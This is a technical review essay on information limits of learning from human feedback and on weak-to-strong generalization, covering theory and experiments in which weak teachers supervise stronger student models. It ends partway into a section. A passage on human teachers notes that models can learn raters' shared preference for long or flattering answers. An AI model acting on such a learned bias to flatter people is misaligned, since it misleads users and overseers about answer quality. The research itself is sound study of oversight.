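They looked for short programs that would get pretrained models to solve the school math problems in GSM8K. The shortest ones mostly contained a compressed prompt with a few worked examples. Without such help, the three models they tested solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%.

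The low number of bits doesn't mean that the task is simple. When the researchers adapted a smaller model, OLMo3-7B, from random parameters, the best accuracy they reached was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. They can't measure C(task), so they have no figure for the information in the model. They may also have missed shorter programs, but that would strengthen the conclusion, because the pretrained model would then need even fewer than 4,358 bits.

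In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, so four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The model has 7.6 billion parameters, but training adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. After training, the model solved 91% of the GSM8K problems.

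The trained model consists of the old model and those 208 bits, so training cannot have added more than 208 bits of information about how to solve the problems. How much training improved the model is less clear, because the paper's text gives the original accuracy as 76%, while a table that takes its baselines from another research group gives it as 88.2%. In that table, the average score across six mathematics tests rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when training can change every parameter.

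Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Such exposure would make the score a poor measure of reasoning ability, but it would also be another way for pretraining to carry information about the target. Their experiments cover only mathematics, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested translation and instruction following and found similar results. Neither study shows that a model needs equally little feedback to learn what people value.

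### Data and inductive bias

Pretraining data carries information about the target when the data would probably have been different if the target had been different. A fixed inductive bias, such as a preference for simple rules, carries no Shannon information about the target because it is the same whatever the target is, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything else. The upper bound is the same for all learners with the same S and P, but their biases affect how close they get to it.

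Suppose again that the feedback reveals the last three digits of a ten-digit binary number, but that only 32 numbers ever occur, those whose second half repeats the first half, such as 0110101101. The feedback still carries three bits. A learner that guesses among all 128 numbers that fit the feedback is right 0.8% of the time. A learner that guesses only repeating numbers has four to choose from and is right 25% of the time. A learner that guesses only numbers whose second half is the first half with every digit flipped is always wrong. If all 1,024 numbers were equally likely, each of these learners would be right 0.8% of the time.

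Whether something counts as data or bias depends on whose uncertainty we are describing. The engineers who built the second learner may have known that repetitive targets are common. Someone who didn't know this could learn it by studying their design, so for that person the design is evidence about the target and belongs in P.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every possible target is equally likely, no inductive bias helps on average. This is Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For any two learning methods, there are, in a precise sense, as many targets for which the first makes fewer errors outside its training data as targets for which the second does. This holds even if the first uses cross-validation, choosing whichever method does best on data held back from training, and the second chooses whichever does worst.

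Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Somebody has tried six kinds, disliked all of them, and wants to predict whether they will like the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so the average error is one half, whether or not the prediction follows the pattern so far.

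Giving equal weight to all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds is the same as tossing a separate coin for each label. Then

I(unseen labels; seen labels) = 0.

The error floor in *The Alignment Bottleneck* depends on a similar assumption, that each example has its own independent target. The no-free-lunch theorem uses the most extreme form of this assumption, a uniform distribution over all possible targets, under which no regularity connects one question with another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier analysis describing this distribution as "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

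Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems look nothing like this. A string of random binary digits has at most a 1 in 512 chance of having a description 10 or more bits shorter than itself. But when they used neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets, most of the label sets became considerably shorter, even after counting the size of the network. They could therefore reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

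They also found that neural networks have a matching bias towards simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences that shorter formulas could generate. GPT-2 models with random parameters already gave higher probabilities to repetitive sequences, and pretraining strengthened this bias. Because the random models had seen no data, their bias was purely inductive.

A preference for simplicity also leads to a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a rule on new cases exceeds its error on n training labels by no more than

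√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description, in a suitable programming language. With 100,000 labels and δ = 1%, the allowance is about 6 percentage points for a rule that fits into 1,000 bits and 19 points for one that needs 10,000. Goldblum and colleagues applied bounds of this type to networks designed for images that they had trained on unrelated tables of data, and the bounds came close to the actual errors. The guarantee is useful only if some short rule fits the labels well, which random labels almost never allow.

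Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered earlier arguments of this kind. The theorems imply that a method works well only if it suits the problems that occur. They do not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, and showing that the distribution is not uniform doesn't identify which method suits it. A reply based on short descriptions simply assumes that targets with short descriptions are more likely. Wolpert also objects that many guarantees average over all questions, including those in the training set, and hold the target fixed while the training data vary, whereas someone choosing a method has the data and doesn't know the target.

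Wolpert is right that any such choice rests on an assumption. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the claim that all methods are equivalent also rests on one, a uniform distribution over problems, which they see no reason to accept. Wolpert argues that the same equivalence appears when one averages over all possible distributions, but this average assumes that those distributions are themselves weighted uniformly. Dropping the uniformity assumption leaves a weaker theorem, that every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

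Neither version of the theorem is enough to show that AI systems have a permanent error. That conclusion requires the answers to new questions to actually be independent of everything the system has learned, which doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can prove, without assumptions, that a system will generalize correctly. The evidence from real data sets counts against such independence.

### What counts as human feedback

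A defender of the feedback-only argument has to decide what "human feedback" includes. If it means only labels, ratings and comparisons, the independence premise is false for most tasks people use language models for. For example, a model that learned chemistry from textbooks has information about chemical questions that did not come from its raters.

Rodriguez Dominguez makes the other choice and includes text that people have written. The chain from the target to the learner may then hold. But the paper's experiments use TinyLlama as an auxiliary signal, and TinyLlama also learned from text that people wrote. If such a model counts as an auxiliary source, then every pretrained model already has one.

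Human text also includes records that are not opinions, such as temperature readings, DNA sequences and the output of computer programs. People chose what to measure and write down, but their beliefs did not determine the results. If these records belong to the human channel, so does much of the information that reaches people from the rest of the world.

Deriving an error floor for this larger channel would require showing that a lot of uncertainty about the target remains even given all of the text. Nobody has shown this. A million pairwise comparisons carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, whereas the models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied learned from terabytes of data. Most of that data is unrelated to any particular target, so its size alone doesn't prove that the channel is adequate. But it includes complaints, reviews, laws and novels, which contain a great deal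 about what people want, though a model that learns this might not act on it.

The capacity limit in *The Alignment Bottleneck* applies to a single response from one person. Many people writing about different experiences can together convey much more, unless they mostly repeat each other.

The best reply for a defender of the impossibility argument is that training texts do repeat each other, including each other's mistakes. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) recounts an early test in which Lin and colleagues asked language models 817 questions, including some about superstitions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to training that makes models imitate what people commonly say. If a larger model is just better at imitation,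 a larger collection of text will not necessarily make it more truthful.

However, people scored 94%, which means that the correct answers were widely available. The models reproduced common statements because they were trained to predict text, and a popular mistake can be a likely continuation. This is a different problem from lacking information about which statements are true.

Whether a model learns the mistakes in its training text also seems to depend on how regular they are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on contradictory answers to the same questions. These models tend to favour the correct answer, probably because correct answers follow common rules while scattered errors have to be memorized individually. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share of probability, measured against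 all the false answers together, was 5 points above the neutral level. When the false answers followed a rule the model could learn, that share fell to 7 points below neutral. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the specific false answer the rule selected.

Models can also surpass the people they imitate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish cases in which a model filters out individual errors, relies on different experts for different subjects, or combines their knowledge to do something new. All three depend on diverse sources.

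So the defender's answer is strongest for mistakes that nearly all authors share and that no recorded measurement contradicts. More text of the same kind would not correct these mistakes, because people would have written the same things whether the shared belief was true or false. More channel capacity would not help either, since even a perfect copy of the text does not show whether the belief is true.

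## Why a student can be more accurate than its teacher

Combining many people's answers largely cancels out scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes. Suppose 101 people answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If they err independently, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because each vote carries 0.029 bits about the correct answer but the majority draws on all 101 votes. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

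Most groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of all questions mislead everybody, and on the rest each person is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more people cannot raise its accuracy above 80%. Errors are correlated when one person's mistake on a question makes others more likely to have made the same mistake.

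### One label for each question

Developers can rarely afford 101 labels per question, so a student model often has to learn from one. The student still averages over labels if a common rule connects the questions, as the cut-off of 0.5 does in the threshold problem. It does so there because it can only choose a cut-off, and no cut-off can fit labels that flip at random between neighbouring numbers. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues extended this kind of result to labels that are wrong more often for one answer than for the other. A learner that knows the two error rates can adjust its training objective to compensate.

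The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Random mistakes on 40% of the numbers don't stop the student from learning the correct cut-off. A teacher who always says yes above 0.6 and no below it is wrong on only 10% of the numbers, but the student will learn the cut-off 0.6 and never improve on it, because this teacher's mistakes follow a rule that the student can represent exactly.

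If the teacher is a model, its mistakes are usually of this regular kind. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such a teacher's labels are a fixed function of the question, so the usual theories of noisy labels, which assume random errors, do not apply. Yet stronger models trained on a weaker model's labels often become more accurate than those labels. OpenAI researchers named this weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. A theory of it has to explain why the student doesn't just learn the teacher's rule, mistakes included.

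### Mistakes with correct neighbours

Lang and colleagues illustrate their answer with a crude teacher. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring all other words. It then repeats all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess when a review contains neither word.

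A student that represents the meaning of a review may be more accurate than its teacher if two conditions hold. The first is robustness, which means that the student gives a review the same label as its neighbours, here its paraphrases. The second is expansion, which means that the reviews the teacher mislabels have many correctly labelled neighbours.

Suppose a teacher labels ten negative reviews. It labels eight correctly but calls the other two positive because they use "incredible" sarcastically. Four of the eight are paraphrases of one sarcastic review, and the other four are paraphrases of the other. A robust student gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, so calling a sarcastic review positive would remove one disagreement with the teacher but add four. The robust student that agrees with the teacher most often therefore labels all ten reviews correctly and disagrees with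 the teacher only on the two sarcastic ones.

The general theorem applies to the reviews of one class, such as all negative ones, that the teacher has labelled. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, d the share on which student and teacher disagree, and r the share on which the student isn't robust. Expansion has strength c if every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews, making up a share x of all the correctly labelled ones, has neighbours among at least a share cx of the mislabelled ones. Provided that α is below one half and d and r are small enough,

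student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α).

In the example, α and d are both 0.2, c is 1 and r is 0, so the bound is 0.1, half the teacher's error. With no expansion, the bound would be 0.4, so the student could be less accurate than the teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, with a student that used pretrained sentence representations. On negative reviews, where the measured expansion was 0.85, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% of the time in five training runs. On positive reviews, where the expansion was only 0.50, the student did not reliably improve on the teacher's error rate of 33%, and was wrong 35% of the time in its worst run. The student did much better than guessing on reviews that the teacher had not labelled, with error rates of at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. The expansion figures may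 be too high, because finding the true minimum was computationally infeasible and the researchers searched only among students they had trained.

*weak to strong generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the student to someone who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences. This reader can't learn the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The analogy also suggests when the theory fails. A textbook that consistently gives the wrong date for a battle is still grammatical, so the reader will learn the wrong date. Similarly, if the teacher's mistakes are neighbours only of each other, a robust student can copy the whole group without any extra disagreement.

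### The disagreement bound

For numerical predictions, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. Let f* be the correct rule, g the teacher's and f the student's. The distance between two rules is the average squared difference between their predictions. From a set V of rules that the student can represent, training picks the f closest to g.

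The theorem assumes that V contains f* and is convex, meaning that V contains every weighted average of two of its members. V is convex, for example, if fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer of a network.

Now move the student's rule a small step towards the truth, to f + λ(f* − f). By convexity the new rule is still in V, so it cannot be closer to the teacher than f is:

E[(g − f − λ(f* − f))²] ≥ E[(g − f)²],

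where E is the average over questions. Expanding the square, dividing by λ and letting λ go to zero gives

E[(g − f)(f* − f)] ≤ 0.

Geometrically, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. The teacher's error is

E[(g − f*)²] = E[(g − f)²] + E[(f − f*)²] − 2E[(g − f)(f* − f)],

and the last term, with its minus sign, cannot be negative. Therefore

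student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The result can fail badly if V doesn't contain the truth. Suppose a student can only give the same answer to two equally common questions. If both correct answers are 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.9 and 0.3, the student learns the average, 0.6. The teacher's error is 0.10, the disagreement is 0.09, and the student's error is 0.01, as the theorem predicts. But if the correct answers are 1 and 0 and the teacher gives 1 and 0.2, the student again learns 0.6. Its error is then 0.26, compared with the teacher's 0.02, because the correct answers differ and the student can't give different answers.

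*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for students of this type, whose rules form a linear space. The student's gain over the teacher is the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent, minus the part of the truth that it cannot represent. In the second example, the gain is 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24. Disagreeing with the teacher therefore helps only to the extent that what the student leaves out is wrong.

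Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a truth slightly outside V. If the best rule in V has error ε, the bound has an extra term proportional to √ε, plus terms for the limited number of labels. The √ε term can be large. If ε is 0.01 and the constant in front of √ε is about 1, the term is about 0.1, which cancels most of the 0.12 gained above.

In the experiments with artificial data, the student's gain in accuracy over its teacher almost exactly equaled the disagreement between them. On a data set about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the eight students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. Each exceeded the teacher's error minus the disagreement, so the simple inequality did not hold. The inequality was still useful for choosing between students, because the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. When the researchers swapped the roles of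 teacher and student, so that the teacher had the better representation, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification with cross-entropy, the loss function developers normally use to train language models. If the student's rules don't form a convex set, the student can average the predictions of k models, which adds an error term to the bound that vanishes as k grows.

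None of this removes teacher errors that the student can represent. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teacher's average error is 5 and the components of the error have the same sizes but different directions. The student's error is 3 if the largest component lies outside what it can represent and 6 if it lies inside, so knowing the teacher's accuracy isn't enough to tell the two situations apart.

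### Labels that look almost random

A student may not learn its teacher's errors even if it can represent all of them. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyze a teacher that learns from a small number of correct labels, ends up barely more accurate than a coin toss, and then labels a much larger set of examples for the student. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so it could copy the teacher exactly. It fits every label it receives, using the smallest weights that do so. Wu and Sahai prove that, with enough of these labels, the student's error on new examples still approaches zero as the problem grows.

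In their model, the correct answer is the sign of a single quantity z, which is one direction in a space of very many features. The student's score for a new example has the form λz plus random noise, where z and the noise have the same spread, and its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π.

Accuracy is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when λ is 1, and 97% when λ is 10. The teacher's rule leans slightly towards z, so each label correlates weakly with z. The student's features vary strongly in the direction of z, so these weak correlations add up across the labels. The influence of the teacher's errors is spread over a huge number of minor directions, each of which hardly affects predictions on new examples. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, where a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, with little harm to its accuracy on new examples.

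This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. A teacher's accuracy on single questions can be close to chance even though its rule as a whole contains useful information about the right direction. The student's features, which represent the results of pretraining, are side information that helps identify that direction. In this model, a student trained on labels from a copy of itself cannot become more accurate than that copy, because its features are no better.

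The theorem requires z to be among the directions that the student's features emphasize. If there are too few labels, the theorem fails and the student also performs at chance. Wu and Sahai expect, but don't prove, that the student would imitate the teacher if the student's features moderately emphasized the teacher's mistaken direction and there were enough labels. So even here the student's success depends on the teacher's errors lying mostly in directions that the student's features de-emphasize.

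### When more training undoes the gain

The theories so far take the features as given. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student network that learns its own features. In the paper's model, images contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. A dog's face might be an easy signal and its tail a hard one. The teacher, a linear network, can only use faces and has to guess when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the student can learn from these what a tail looks like. The student then recognizes dogs from their tails alone. This works only if pictures with both signals are common enough.

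The student's accuracy also depends on how much data it gets and how long it trains. In a simulation, the teacher was right 85% of the time. A student with 75 labels memorized the noise in its pictures and ended up about as accurate as the teacher. A student with 2,000 labels fitted them all and was still more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000 labels, the student soon became almost perfect, but further training made it less accurate.

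Oh and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, there is an early stopping point at which the student gives the true answer even for the training examples that the teacher mislabelled. They observed the later decline but did not prove that it must happen. They attribute the decline to the correctly labelled pictures having little influence on training once the student fits them well. The mislabelled pictures of tails then dominate, and the student starts to lose what it had learned about tails.

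With modified images of handwritten digits, the student's accuracy relative to its teacher also rose and then fell as the number of examples increased. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by several points between runs, so this is weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

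*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes early stopping as a cut-off. When training stops, the student has copied the teacher's simpler components, up to the complexity of the target, and has barely begun to learn the more complex ones. Early stopping helps only if the teacher's errors are in those more complex components.

Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting training time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give teacher and student the same linear features and training method, and train both to completion. If the teacher's rule has 100 weights, 100 of its numerical predictions, used as labels, are normally enough to determine all the weights, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, the student can reproduce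 only part of the rule. It improves on the teacher if the missing part contains more error than truth, so too many labels can be as bad as too few. Depending on the noise and the features, the student may beat the teacher with any number of labels below 100, only within one range, or within two separate ranges.

This kind of improvement is possible only if the teacher has errors that the student can correct. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a method that penalizes large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, a student that learns from its predictions by ordinary ridge regression never does better than the teacher, whatever penalty the student uses. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the student can sometimes compensate with its own. A student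 can also beat an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty varies across features in a way that suits the task.

There is also a limit on how far a student can improve while agreeing with its teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classification that

student's error ≥ teacher's error − C√(disagreement),

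where C is a positive constant. Ordinary training on the teacher's labels tries to make the disagreement as small as possible, and the better it succeeds, the less room there is for the student to surpass the teacher.

According to the LessWrong post, the effect should disappear when a very strong student learns from a very weak teacher, because the student would eventually be able to predict the teacher's mistakes. The post adds that the student may have to be much stronger than the teacher to do this, just as emulating an old games console takes a far more powerful computer than the console. It suggests limiting the total influence of the teacher's labels so that producing more of them can't force the student to copy the teacher. Wu and Sahai show that being able to represent its teacher doesn't by itself make a student imitate it. But their results don't refute the worry about stronger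 students, because a stronger student may also find its teacher's mistakes easier to represent.

### A different independence assumption

The theories of weak-to-strong generalization therefore have their own independence assumption. The impossibility argument assumes that, given the feedback, nothing else the learner has is related to the target. The possibility results assume that the teacher's errors are mostly unrelated to the patterns the student learns easily. This assumption has an exact form for the linear students in Li and Cai, where the student removes the teacher's error completely if the error is orthogonal to every rule the student can represent. Orthogonal here means that the average product of the error and the rule is zero.

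Human teachers probably make some errors that meet this condition and some that do not. A tired rater's occasional slips follow no simple pattern, so a student is unlikely to reproduce them on new questions. But if raters share a preference for long or flattering answers, the student will learn it, because a language model can easily represent that preference.

Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's cannot show which kind of error is present. Li and Cai prove this with two situations in which the questions, the teacher's predictions and the student's predictions are all identical. The teacher's predictions include a component that the student can't represent. In one situation that component is correct and the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's, while in the other it is a mistake and the student's error is 3 lower. Any method that judges whether the student has improved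 without using correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. A sample of correct labels can show whether the student has improved, but detecting a gain or loss half as large takes roughly four times as many labels.

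## Experiments with weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model, the student, stands in for the AI system. The researchers had the correct labels but hid them from the student and used them only to grade it.

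The teacher is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels new examples, and the student, a larger pretrained model, learns from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learns from correct labels instead, and its accuracy serves as the student's ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

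A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student used a DINO model, a network that had learned to represent images without labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%. It recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 42%, of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling. A student that used a weaker DINO model reached 60.7% but recovered 58% of its gap, because its ceiling was 63.7%. So a student that recovers more of the gap isn't always more accurate.

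### Language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

In nearly every case the student was more accurate than its teacher, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered more than 40% when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Results were worst for reward modeling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%.

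These gains alone don't show that pretraining supplied information missing from the labels, because a student can also outperform its teacher by combining many labels.

Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude from the poor results on this task that training from human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman systems unless researchers improve the method.

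Their most successful improvement adds a confidence term to training, which rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they differ from the teacher's labels. For the largest students, the training target becomes 25% the teacher's label and 75% the student's current answer. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 10% but the student's answer is "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 78%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were similar in size. The research group EleutherAI compared several methods in its own experiments and found possible signs of consistent improvement only for a confidence term of this kind.

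In reward modeling, the student recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the performance gap when it was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which answers people preferred.

### How human teachers might differ

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily imitate a human supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models.

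The students had probably also seen similar questions and answers in their pretraining text. A superhuman system might have knowledge that nobody has written down, and weak labels might not bring it out as easily. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the results to questions that people can't answer. But it doesn't support the feedback-only argument, because answers in the pretraining text are side information. The DINO students also improved on their teacher, even though their pretraining included no labels.

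People may be able to label only the easier questions reliably. To study this, the researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models got better at somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as they had without this training, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties.

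### Learning the teacher's mistakes

On yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. The students in these experiments often agreed with their teachers more than that, so they must have copied some mistakes.

Longer training could make this worse. In reward modeling with a much smaller teacher, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Since no examples had been repeated, Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning to predict the teacher's errors, not memorizing examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on other examples achieved only about a third of this improvement.

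Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. If stronger students were simply better at predicting their teachers, we would expect them to copy more. The training was short, however, so the result doesn't show what a large student would do with many more labels.

The students' internal activity also contained information that was missing from their answers. A linear probe is a simple rule for predicting an answer from a model's internal activity. On a selection of language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels were right 72% of the time on the original pretrained models. After the models were trained on a weak teacher's labels, new probes were right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the models' own answers. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the models' activity, even where the models still gave the teacher's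 wrong answer.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, which is training one model to reproduce another's predictions, and gave students far more of their teachers' output. The students learned only from the probabilities that a teacher gave to each possible next word fragment, on up to 512 billion fragments of text. A student larger than its teacher could become better than the teacher at predicting real text, but with enough of the teacher's output it lost this advantage and ended up matching the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger student can represent the teacher's rule, so it will reproduce that rule everywhere once it has seen the teacher's predictions on enough text.

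The teacher's full probabilities convey much more about its rule than yes-or-no labels do, so a student that receives only labels would probably take longer to copy the teacher. Human raters also can't produce billions of judgments, but a reward model trained on their ratings can score any number of answers, so a language model has many more chances to learn the reward model's mistakes.

### Students with more or less pretraining

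The most direct way to test whether pretraining supplies the missing information is to vary the amount of pretraining and keep the teacher's labels fixed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The teachers were models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters.

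Each student learned from 4,000 labels in which its teacher predicted which of two answers people would prefer. One data set concerned helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not improve on the teacher. Those checkpoints cover only about 3% of Pythia's pretraining, because its developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start. Students from later checkpoints did improve on the teacher, and their accuracy rose with further pretraining until it levelled off and began to fluctuate. OLMo followed the same general pattern.

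The student's size and the teacher's labels stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. The student was seven times as large as its teacher but gained nothing from its size until it had learned enough from text. This is strong evidence against applying the feedback-only limit to pretrained models, at least for these two model families and for predicting human preferences.

Yao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the checkpoints, using correct labels, and compared the probes' accuracy with the students'. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the students' accuracy explained by a straight-line fit. For comparison, it also gives R² for the checkpoint's loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

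| Model and data set | R² with probe accuracy | R² with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The paper concludes that probes predict a student's success substantially better than loss does. This is true of three rows, but in the last row the two predict it about equally well. The probe figures also cover only the first 50 checkpoints, when both accuracies were mostly rising, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. A close relationship is also unsurprising because the paper describes the students as linear output layers on frozen models. Student and probe are therefore both linear rules that use the same internal activity, with the student fitted to the teacher's labels and the probe to correct ones.

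### The warm-start theorem

Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a question is a list of d numbers, x, and the correct answer depends only on where x lies along one direction u. The student has its own direction w, and training turns w a little after each label. The function that gives the answer has no linear or quadratic trend to help the student find u when w is far from it.

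If w starts at random and d is large, w is almost at right angles to u. Training on a number of labels proportional to d then fails to bring w noticeably closer to u, even if every label is correct. So training fails here because the method can't find u from such a poor start, not because the labels lack information.

Pretraining provides a better start. The theorem represents it as finding the direction in which unlabelled questions vary most, and assumes that this direction is close to u. The weak labels then determine which way along this line the student should point, and further training adjusts w. After t steps, the expected squared distance between w and u is at most

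k D₀ + (1 − k) D₁,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ is the squared distance from u to the edge of the region where training works. D₁ is a smaller distance that depends on the learning rate and on the bias in the teacher's labels. The weight k starts at 1 and shrinks with every step, so the bound falls towards a level that a biased teacher keeps above zero. This resembles the plateau in the experiments.

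For three example functions, the region in which training provably works extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from u, so the theorem applies only if pretraining has found almost the right direction before the student sees any labels. The bound also doesn't include the teacher's distance from u, so it guarantees that the student beats the teacher only if the teacher is further from u than the bound allows the student to be.

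Simulations suggest that the useful region is much larger, up to about 50 degrees. In one simulation, a student that started further from u than its teacher still ended up closer to u, provided the learning rate was suitable. After very long training, students slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level of error.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization, but they accept that some theoretical models don't require it. Busbridge and colleagues provide a practical exception. Their students learned from their teachers' predictions from the beginning, and some still surpassed their teachers. The checkpoints show that pretraining can determine whether a student improves on its teacher. They don't show whether it does so by adding information or by making the information in the labels easier to learn from.

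### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

The theories in the previous section predict that a student will gain less if it tends to make the same errors as its teacher. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

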